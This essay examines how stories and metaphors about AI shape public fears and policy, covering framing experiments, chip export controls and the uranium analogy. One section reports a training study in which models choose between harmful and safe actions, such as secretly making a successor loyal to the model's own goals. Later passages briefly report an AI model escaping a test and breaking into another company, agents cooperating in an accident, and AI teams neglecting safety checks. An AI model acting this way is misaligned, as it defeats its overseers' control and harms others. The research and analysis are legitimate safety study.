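*Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019) surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction about AI and sorted their ideas into four hopes, each with a matching fear.

| Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|
| Much longer lives | Losing one's identity |
| A life free of work | Becoming redundant |
| Machines that fulfil one's desires | People no longer needing one another |
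| Power over others | Machines turning against us |

Control links each hope to its fear. In a lecture for the University of Cambridge, Dihal explained that people imagine machines with human qualities because a machine would need them to fulfil people's hopes. The same qualities would let it refuse. This explanation fits the robots of *R.U.R.* but not Lucian's pestle, which never chooses anything.

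Only one of the four fears is about an uprising, so people who discuss AI through rebellious servants are using a small part of what writers have imagined. People in other countries would probably draw on different stories. One of Japan's best-known fictional robots is Astro Boy, a child hero who has protected people in comics and cartoons since the 1950s.

Cave and Dihal also argue that such visions can influence how people develop and regulate AI, even when they have little to do with the real technology. That may be true, but a catalogue of stories can't establish it, because it contains no information about the audience.

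### What people compare AI to

*Scary Robots*, a 2019 public survey, presented people who had heard of AI with Cave and Dihal's eight hopes and fears. Such a survey can measure how people react to ideas a researcher suggests, but not whether they would have thought of those ideas themselves.

For *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to complete the phrase "AI is like" with their own comparison, and collected 11,790 usable answers between May 2023 and August 2024. The most common comparisons were with a tool and a brain, at 10% each, followed by a search engine at 9%. Robots made up 8%, including some references to the *Terminator* films. Another 4% chose a genie, a wizard or a fortune teller, and 1% chose a figure from folklore. Only 57 people, or 0.5%, compared AI to a thief.

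Even the people who compared AI to magical beings were rarely repeating the warnings in the old tales. Those who chose a genie mostly meant that AI's abilities seem magical, and one of the folklore answers was a fairy godmother who helps with whatever you need. Stuart Russell uses the genie to warn about badly specified wishes, but much of the public seems to think of AI as a genie that grants wishes as intended.

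The wording of the question probably contributed to this. Cheng and colleagues asked for the best metaphor for how AI works, so even someone terrified of AI might describe its mechanism rather than its danger, for example by answering "a search engine".

The comparisons people made were weakly correlated with their attitudes toward AI. Age, gender, ethnicity, use of AI tools and the date of the survey together explained 12% of the variation in how much people trusted AI. Adding the type of metaphor explained about another 3%. For willingness to use AI, the figures were 10% and 2%. People who compared AI to a god or a brain tended to trust it more, and people who called it a thief trusted it less. The survey didn't measure worry, so it can't show whether people who think of genies or robots are more afraid.

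It also can't show that the metaphors caused the attitudes. An illustrator who believes an AI company has copied their work may distrust AI first and call it a thief afterwards. The same problem applies to the changes over time. During the survey period, human-like comparisons became 34% more common, and the metaphors became warmer. New metaphors might have made people friendlier towards AI, but millions of people were also starting to use chatbots that talk like helpful assistants, which could explain both the new metaphors and any friendlier attitudes.

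### Crime as a beast or a virus

Maas describes the best-known experiment on whether a metaphor changes opinions. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a short report on crime in an imaginary city. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half that it was a virus infecting the city, but both versions had the same crime statistics. When the students proposed solutions, 74% of those who had read about a beast favoured policing and punishment, compared with 56% of those who had read about a virus.

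In a second experiment the two reports differed by a single word, and the gap was almost as large, at 71% to 54%. Hardly anyone thought the metaphor had influenced them, and most people said the statistics had. The metaphor seemed to work by affecting how people understood what came after it. When it came at the end of the report, it had no effect on which aspects of the problem people wanted to investigate. Giving a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading the report also had no effect on the solutions people proposed.

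If one word can do this, a golem or an atomic bomb at the start of an article about AI might affect readers strongly, but other researchers had trouble getting the same result. In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) ran four experiments in the Netherlands and the United States, and added a version that simply called crime a "problem". In the largest, with 1,026 people, an enforcement measure was the first choice of 53% of those who read about a beast, 55% of those who read about a virus and 56% of those who read about a problem. Differences this small could be due to chance.

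Steen and colleagues did find that reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, whichever word the report used. In two of the experiments, they asked for people's preferences before and after the report. In the American one, average support for enforcement rose from 0.75 to 1.15 on a scale from 0 to 2.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky, who ran the original study, replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015). They argued that Americans had come to see one of the five policies on offer, neighbourhood watch programmes, differently, rating it as closer to law enforcement in 2011 but closer to social reform in 2014. After reclassifying it and combining Steen's largest experiment with a new one of their own, they found that 34.0% of the beast group chose enforcement, compared with 29.6% of the virus group.

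Reclassifying answers after a disappointing result can let researchers find what they hope for, although here they had new ratings to justify it. Their other new experiment is more convincing because it left out neighbourhood watch and offered only police patrols or education reform. Patrols were the choice of 61.0% of the beast group and 53.4% of the virus group, a gap of about eight points, which is less than half the gap in the first experiment. In 2011 Thibodeau and Boroditsky had described the metaphor's effect as larger than the difference between Democrats and Republicans, but in this experiment the parties were 22 points apart.

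A German replication with 115 people did not settle the dispute. Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, reported a success, but only after excluding the quarter of answers that mixed both kinds of measure, and with a one-sided statistical test. When they counted the mixed answers the way the original experiment did, the difference was no longer significant.

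*Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) combined the results of experiments on 34,783 people and found that political metaphors influenced beliefs and attitudes on average. The effects were larger when the metaphor organised the whole message than when it appeared only in the choice of words. For example, a news report can treat an election as a game by concentrating on who is ahead in the polls, without using words such as "race". Coverage of AI that concentrates on whether the United States or China is winning does something similar. If this finding carries over to AI, such coverage may influence readers more than a passing mention of the Manhattan Project.

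### Do warnings of extinction crowd out other worries?

Some critics object to frightening stories about AI because they think the stories distract people from harm that AI already does. Several specialists interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022) held this view. One arts and humanities scholar said that thought experiments about superintelligence are vivid and easy to talk about, but this does not make superintelligence the greatest risk.

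*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, on whether stories of AI catastrophe draw attention away from present harms. Some people read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. In two of the experiments, the headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, and people still rated those harms as more likely than catastrophe.

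One exception came in the second experiment, where people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after a correction for the large number of hypotheses. A larger experiment a month later found no such drop, so the first result was probably due to chance.

This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed supply of worry, so that fearing extinction leaves less for other risks. It does not show what happens after years of such headlines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on human-like descriptions of AI, also points out that the experiments leave open whether governments and funders get distracted. They may face a trade-off that readers don't, because money spent on one risk can't be spent on another.

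Present harms may also hold people's attention better. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health, and that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public action. Several of the researchers work for campaign and policy groups, so they were looking for messages that mobilise people, which may not be the ones that inform people best.

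### Wording, warnings and analogies

People often criticise journalists for writing as if AI systems think and decide. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such language matters by giving Americans seven or eight pages of articles about AI. One version stated that nobody understood how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and another that nobody understood "the mechanisms behind them". Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading, and the human-like language made little or no difference to their views on losing control of AI, on safety testing or on who is responsible when AI does harm.

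Another 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks, one of which said that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. Their views changed substantially, and they began to describe AI in more human terms. Hou and colleagues included this group to check that one sitting could change opinions. They did not test a version without the nuclear comparison, so it is unclear how much the comparison contributed, if anything.

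These results resemble what Steen and colleagues found about crime, where reading about the problem had an effect but the choice of metaphor apparently did not. People who read that AI may be catastrophic become more worried about catastrophe. There is much less evidence that it matters whether the warning refers to the golem, the sorcerer's apprentice or the atomic bomb.

Experiments that test whether these stories change what people fear are hard to find. Such an experiment would give several groups the same warning about AI, accompanied by the golem, the Manhattan Project, a reassuring precedent such as the railways, or no story at all. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* varies the wording, and *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) varies whether an imaginary assistant acts autonomously, which is roughly the difference between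 an enchanted broom and Frankenstein's creature. For now, claims that a particular myth has made the public fear the wrong danger are guesses.

### When AI systems read about AI

Language models are also trained on stories about AI, including science fiction and warnings from safety researchers. A model learns to predict how a text continues, so if someone tells it that it is an AI assistant, it may act like the AIs in its training text. Researchers use the term "self-fulfilling misalignment" for cases where a model behaves badly partly because its training text says that AIs behave badly.

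Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training four models whose training text differed only in its coverage of AI. The first was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers filtered out most discussion of AI, along with text about hostile fictional machines such as HAL 9000 from *2001: A Space Odyssey*. For the third and fourth, they added invented documents to the ordinary text. In the third model's documents, AIs make harmful choices, while in the fourth's they face similar temptations and behave well. Other language models wrote the documents, which included news articles, research papers, science fiction and film plots and made up about 1% of the training text.

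The researchers then gave each model thousands of situations with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. Some situations matched those in the invented documents. Others came from textbooks and had no matching documents, to test whether the models applied what they had learned to new situations.

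| What the model read | Harmful choices, matching questions | Harmful choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Training on text about AI made these models choose worse, because the model trained on little of it made fewer harmful choices. Adding documents about bad AIs had only a small effect, and none on questions without matching documents. Adding examples of good AIs had by far the largest effect, which carried over to those questions. A model choosing at random would score 50%, so even the worst result does not indicate a model that aims to cause harm.

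Tice and colleagues then trained all four models further on the same examples and feedback, as developers normally do before release. When they also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read examples of good AIs made harmful choices 9% of the time, against 34% for the model that had read ordinary text. The model that had read extra documents about bad AIs now did better than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away later. But the harm lasted when they added the documents about bad AIs only near the end of the first stage of training.

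These results may not apply to the systems people use. The models were small and far behind the best available, and training each version several times was too expensive. The models also chose between two written options, which is very different from spending hours on a task with access to a company's computers. And the filter removed technical writing about AI as well as fiction, so the experiment cannot show how much of the harm came from stories, or what a model learns from a particular story such as the golem.

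The experiment does not suggest that people should stop publishing warnings about AI. The safest model was trained on all the usual warnings, plus examples of AI behaving well. Many of those examples describe an AI that considers a harmful action and rejects it, and they would be hard to write without describing the danger.

The results also don't show whether the stories are accurate, since the documents that improved the models were made up. A model might likewise learn to resist being switched off from a garbled account of the golem or the invented story of the drone. That would give developers a reason to choose their training text more carefully, but it would not be evidence that either event took place.

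If AI systems sought power mainly because they were trained on so many texts that describe them doing so, the predictions in those texts would be right about the outcome but possibly wrong about the cause. Russell's argument about incomplete objectives, for example, does not depend on what a machine has read. The cause matters for prevention, because different training text would remove a habit learned from stories but would not fix an incomplete objective.

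## Did the stories steer researchers and governments towards some dangers and away from others?

Researchers choose their topics and governments write their rules over many years, so nobody can run a controlled experiment to test a story's influence on them. The evidence has to come from dates, documents and the recollections of the people involved. Four findings together would show that a distorted story had steered a decision: the story was already in circulation, the people who decided relied on it, an accurate version would have led them to decide differently, and no other cause explains the decision as well.

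Relying on a story is different from quoting it. President Johnson's private note about Munich is evidence of reliance, because he had no audience to persuade. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), a history of American controls on computer chips based on interviews with more than two dozen officials, describes a story used in diplomacy. In January 2023, Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser, wanted Japan and the Netherlands to join the controls. He gave his counterparts three arrows stitched together, an allusion to a Japanese parable about strength in numbers. This gift is not evidence of reliance. The United States had imposed its own controls three months earlier, so the parable cannot have caused them.

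### Obedient brooms and rebellious robots

People told fables about literal obedience long before anyone studied misspecified objectives in computers. Norbert Wiener cited them in 1960, and Stuart Russell and Nate Soares did so more than fifty years later. But neither Russell's argument nor Soares's depends on them. Programs have also followed their objectives too literally in practice, like the one that circled in a boat race to collect points. A correct version of the sorcerer's apprentice story would have drawn attention to off switches, which Soares and his colleagues were already working on.

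The genie may have had more influence. It suggests a servant that does not grasp what people mean, which may have encouraged Soares's institute to treat specifying the right objective as a central problem. But the software of the time explains that focus at least as well. The boat-racing program, for example, had no concept of a race, so someone had to write a scoring rule for it.

Tales of revolt seem to have had almost the opposite effect from the one people suspect. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, summarised several years of conferences and an essay collection on whether machines might overtake human intelligence. Nearly all the careful accounts rejected the robot uprising as a fantasy that gives machines human motives. They argued that a very capable machine might harm people out of indifference, because its goals took no account of them. Critics nevertheless went on attacking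 the plots of films, and some attributed those plots to researchers who had disowned them. Eden co-edited the collection and wanted the subject taken seriously, so this is not a neutral account. If it is right, though, *The Terminator* made the danger easier to dismiss. (Eden also calls that film's plot a variation of the "Golem fairytale", though no early golem had an army.)

Researchers can reject the idea of a malicious machine and still worry, as in the stories, that one AI could overpower everyone. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) sees echoes of Asimov's robots and HAL 9000 in such scenarios. But a resemblance doesn't show that the stories shaped the scenarios. The robots of *R.U.R.*, the best-known story of revolt, are mass-produced and rebel together, so the play is a poor source for the idea of a single ruler. In 1965, nineteen years before *The Terminator*,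 the mathematician I. J. Good described machines that design better machines. If each improvement speeds up the next, whichever system starts first may leave the others behind. That reasoning may be mistaken, but it leads to one dominant AI without relying on any story.

Recent evidence fits the picture of a lone machine poorly. About 1,200 agents took part in OpenAI's accident of July 2026, and they helped one another. Planning only for a single brilliant machine that rebels is harder to justify now than it was in 1965.

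### How chips came to be treated like uranium

The bomb is a better candidate, because some policy proposals now base their measures on the nuclear comparison. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". Sellers would need a licence for high-end chips and would have to identify each buyer, and buyers would report every resale or move. Officers would visit data centres, tamper-evident cameras would confirm that the chips were still there, and inspectors would verify that obsolete chips were out of use. The aim is to keep the chips from terrorists and small hostile states.

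These three writers say openly that they prefer to compare AI to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons because comparisons to electricity, ordinary software or the printing press fail to emphasise the danger to national security. This is a reason for people who already accept the danger to think the comparison useful, but it doesn't give anyone else a reason to accept the danger.

The American controls on chips had begun several years earlier. In 2019, according to The Wire China, President Trump's first administration stopped the Chinese company Huawei from buying American technology without a licence. The restriction had little effect, because companies said that goods that had never been shipped from America were not American exports. In 2020 the government used an obscure regulation, the foreign direct product rule, to claim authority over goods made anywhere in the world with American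 tools or know-how. It also pressed the Netherlands not to sell China the most advanced chipmaking machines.

Around the same time, two institutions were working out how to keep the American lead in AI: the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up and Eric Schmidt chaired, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Chris McGuire, who led research at the commission, recalled realising that "we had a chokepoint in the semiconductor supply chain" and that Trump's officials had shown how to use it. In 2021 the commission recommended export controls. By then McGuire and several CSET scholars had joined the Biden administration, where they turned the idea into a plan.

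In September 2022 Sullivan said that staying a couple of generations ahead of China was no longer enough and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". On 7 October the government restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them.

A full statement of the uranium comparison came sixteen months later. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, put it in an appendix. Their main argument does not use it. They say that governments can control computing power more easily than data or algorithms for four reasons:

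- Large AI projects are easy to detect, because they need thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity.
- A seller can refuse to hand over a physical chip.
- Computing power is easy to measure.
- A very small number of companies control some steps of chip production.

All four are claims about chips, and they would be just as true if nobody had ever enriched uranium.

The appendix compares producing nuclear material with producing AI models. Miners dig up uranium ore and process it into a powder called yellowcake, which an enrichment plant turns into fuel or, with more enrichment, bomb material. Factories turn raw materials into chips, which developers use to train a model that may be harmless or dangerous, depending on its abilities. Both processes are slow and expensive, and an inspector could monitor either. According to a footnote, the comparison is inexact because a chip does the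 processing rather than being processed, so it is like a centrifuge, the spinning machine that enriches uranium. Hendrycks and colleagues use a third comparison, in which making a chip is like enriching uranium.

| Nuclear technology | AI, in the appendix's diagram | AI, in its footnote | AI, in the plan to guard chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium before enrichment | Chips | Data | No clear counterpart |
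| Centrifuge | No clear counterpart | Chip | No clear counterpart |
| Enrichment | Training a model | Training a model | Making chips |
| Enriched uranium | Trained model | Trained model | Chips |

Whether enriched uranium is compared to chips or to the trained model affects what governments would guard most closely. Chips are objects that officials can count and lock up, while a trained model is a file. The footnote seems closest to the truth, and it makes a weakness of chip controls easier to see. Chinese companies have rented time on restricted chips in other countries, whereas nobody can enrich uranium by renting a centrifuge over the internet. The plan from Hendrycks and colleagues is better than its slogan, because it also proposes separate protection for model files.

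### Where the comparison fails

Sastry and colleagues list most of the problems themselves. Enriched uranium has few uses, whereas a capable model has many. Uranium and plutonium are radioactive, which helps border guards find them and inspectors check what a country has declared, but chips give off no such signal. The nuclear rules also took decades to develop, mostly in response to crises, and are a patchwork.

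The most serious difference appears when information leaks. As the Soviet case showed, someone with a bomb design still has to make the fissile material, whereas someone with a model's weights needs only computers to run it. Running a model takes much less computing power than training it, so anyone with moderate expertise who obtains the weights can skip training, the stage that the controls are supposed to make difficult. Even a government with perfect control over chips could therefore lose control of a model if its developer published the weights.

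The comparison also makes chip controls seem more lasting than they are likely to be. Nuclear bombs need enriched uranium or plutonium, and nobody expects that to change. But better hardware and algorithms keep reducing the cost of a given level of AI ability, and Sastry and colleagues expect this to gradually weaken many controls. Small, specialised models may also be dangerous without needing many chips.

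AI Frontiers goes further and argues that AI has no ingredient that governments can withhold as they withhold uranium. Smugglers already move chips, China may learn to make its own, and better software can partly compensate for worse hardware. On this view, controls can delay the technology's spread but not prevent it. That is persuasive about the long run, but for now chip production is in some ways more concentrated than the production of sensitive nuclear goods. Each of the goods that nuclear exporters monitor has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company.

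*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews nuclear inspections alongside controls on chemical weapons ingredients and the duties of banks. Customers' transactions have to pass through banks, much as remote users' work has to pass through the companies that rent them computing power, so the comparison with banks covers the remote access that the comparison with uranium misses.

### What moved the officials

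The published order of events is evidence against the uranium comparison having caused the 2022 controls. Officials could have had the comparison in mind earlier, since everyone involved knew something about nuclear history, but they gave other reasons. The rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Federal Register, 2022), cites human rights abuses and China's military modernisation, including the development of weapons of mass destruction. It mentions nuclear weapons because Chinese supercomputers might help to develop them, and does not compare chips to them.

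Alan Estevez, who ran the office in charge of the controls, gave a simpler reason in The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work*. He expected AI to drive future military operations and wanted American forces to keep their advantage. "We never put U.S. forces into a fair fight," he said. He compared access to the best chips to better radar. A former official may give a neater account of his motives years later, but this one matches what Sullivan said at the time.

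Safety researchers had some influence too. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a hostile account of the controls, traces the idea of governing AI through computing power to their circles, including a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI. It says that a general concern about misuse became a policy of slowing China down in 2021 and 2022, and that this policy has blocked international agreement on safety. If that is right, attention did move from one danger to another. But officials took from the researchers the idea that chips are scarce and controllable, which is a fact about the industry. They used that idea against China because they saw China as a rival.

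The Biden administration's last rule, in January 2025, looks more like nuclear policy. It created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and model weights, with three tiers of restrictions, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). Estevez says that buyers of large quantities would have had to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and remote access. United States Studies Centre's *The US AI Diffusion Rule* reports that Kevin Wolf, an export official under President Obama, said the Biden administration had judged AI applications to be "as sensitive as nuclear weapons". This is the best evidence that the bomb influenced an actual rule, but Wolf was describing other people's reasoning. Carnegie Endowment later interpreted the rule as a compromise between controlling AI, promoting American technology and gaining leverage over undecided countries, and the nuclear comparison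 explains only the first of these aims.

The comparison of chips to enriched uranium had little influence on the next administration. In February 2025 Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. According to NIPP (2026), the Commerce Department withdrew the rule three months later, two days before it was to take effect, though Estevez says that it is still on the books and merely unenforced. That summer, *AI chip smuggling 'gets more airtime than it should'* (Combs, 2025) reported that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, was playing down smuggling and had said that chips were not "like a bag of diamonds". In August the government lifted a ban on selling certain chips to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue, which it would not have done if it had really thought of chips as enriched uranium.

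The nuclear comparison has probably influenced proposals more than law. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) reuses the diagram of the two production lines to argue for an international agency backed by control over chips. Hatz's review found the same reasoning about controlling inputs in several other proposals. All of them concentrate on who gets the means to build AI. They would give much less protection against a system escaping from a company allowed to own its chips.

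### Asilomar and the companies' influence

At the 1975 Asilomar conference, Berg and his colleagues kept ethics, weapons and commerce off the agenda. AI companies have also had a large part in deciding which dangers people discuss. The 2017 meeting that produced the Asilomar AI Principles deliberately recalled the biologists' conference. The usual story of the 1975 conference leaves out the public money and the fear of legislation that made scientists comply. This error would favour the companies, because an official who knew about those pressures might have trusted voluntary promises less.

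Evidence that any official relied on the Asilomar story is much harder to find. Companies also have influence for simpler reasons, since they own the models, employ most of the experts and can afford lobbyists. The makers of chip-manufacturing equipment did not need the story to persuade many American officials that narrow, carefully aimed rules would be enough, and they kept a great deal of their Chinese business. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) describes a case from more than twenty years before Asilomar, when cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 to discuss the threat of regulation and decided to ask for more research.

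### Dangers without a famous story

If stories direct attention, dangers that lack one should suffer neglect. Three are worth checking.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their future without any machine seizing it. Governments, economies and cultures serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI takes over those roles, people become less needed and may lose influence.

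The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes a sudden AI catastrophe from one that builds up gradually. In the second kind, smaller harms such as manipulation and cyberattacks weaken a society until it collapses under a shock it could once have survived.

The newest of the three comes from *Aligning AI Teams*, published in November 2026 by Srinivasan and colleagues. They found that teams of AI agents could act less safely than a single agent, largely because responsibility was spread among them. Agents in teams did less checking, and they more often ignored problems or passed them on. Letting the agents criticise one another did not reliably help, but naming one as safety lead did.

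Publication dates are weak evidence that researchers neglected a danger. Kasirzadeh's paper first appeared in 2024, so all three works are recent, while Good's argument about self-improving machines dates from 1965. But Samuel Butler imagined a gradual handover to machines in 1863, and nobody could have studied how teams of capable agents behave before such agents existed. *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that compares chips to uranium, has sections on the erosion of control and on groups of AI agents, but its two main remedies, threatening to sabotage a rival's project and keeping track of chips, would do little about either.

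Government policy offers better evidence that slow and widely shared harms got less attention, at least from the American and British governments. O'Sullivan points out that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mentioned civil rights, competition, labour and discrimination, but placed its strongest requirements on developers of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Britain set up a taskforce, now the AI Security Institute, to focus on extreme risks.

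The lack of a story is only one possible reason why some dangers are neglected. Another is that they are harder to regulate. A regulator can measure the computing power behind a model and require its developer to report it, but nobody can identify which model or developer caused people to lose too much influence over their society. Such gradual harms would be hard to regulate even if a well-known story described them. Unclear responsibility in a team of AI agents is easier to deal with, because a developer can assign responsibility. If that danger is still neglected in a few years, the difficulty of writing rules will not be a good explanation.

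### Does talk of extinction serve the industry?

Some critics worry less about any single story than about who tells it. In September 2026 a young researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, complains that journalists hardly questioned this because they assumed that the people who build AI must know best. He argues that the industry has set the terms of the debate by drawing on a long tradition of tales about intelligent machines and by promoting a myth of brilliant men whose work is beyond everyone else. The myth implies that AI, as the product of special genius, must be especially dangerous.

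O'Sullivan calls the warnings "politics masked as predictions". On this view, company leaders who speak of a catastrophe that only they can prevent present themselves as humanity's reluctant guardians, who need enormous investment, little regulation and a great deal of power. People then stop talking about the warehouse worker whose movements are dictated by an algorithm. Kayser-Bril compares AI companies with cigarette companies, which tried to make a proven harm look doubtful. On Kayser-Bril's account, AI companies instead fill the debate with harms that have not happened yet.

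Researchers who take extinction seriously reply that the argument is older than the companies. Good's paper and Wiener's warning date from the 1960s, and in 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that self-preservation might be a basic drive in advanced AI. None of the three was selling a chatbot. Eden adds that the serious versions of the argument don't depend on the hostile robots that make it sound like fiction. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky think nobody should build superintelligence at all, a view the industry would seem to have little reason to spread.

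In December 2025, O'Sullivan could still call the extreme risks hypothetical. Since then, an OpenAI model has escaped from a test and broken into another company. This was far less serious than extinction, but the technical arguments predicted this kind of behaviour, and the critics' account of the industry's motives doesn't explain it.

Some of O'Sullivan's own evidence also counts against the idea that talk of extinction helped the industry avoid regulation. In 2023, the American government responded to such talk by putting its heaviest duties on the largest developers. The industry got more of what it wanted from a later administration that preferred to talk about opportunity. That administration, whose vice president dismissed safety concerns, withdrew the January 2025 rule that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, had attacked as a "regulatory morass".

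The critics are still right that an insider's estimate of the odds is not an argument, and that a sincere warning can be good for business. Ball's question about where such warnings come from deserves an answer each time. In *AI going rogue*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) more usefully review the unstated assumptions in arguments about existential risk, which readers can examine no matter who makes the arguments. They also note that a speech to the European Parliament echoed the warning of a "risk of extinction from AI", a phrase from a 2023 statement that AI scientists and company heads signed together. The speech supports both sides, because it shows that politicians were listening to experts, some of whom were selling the product.

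Claims about motives also need evidence. Kayser-Bril can say what the cigarette executives decided at the Plaza Hotel. A similar record from an AI company, showing that its leaders tried to escape regulation by spreading warnings they did not believe, would be much stronger evidence than the observation that the warnings serve their interests.
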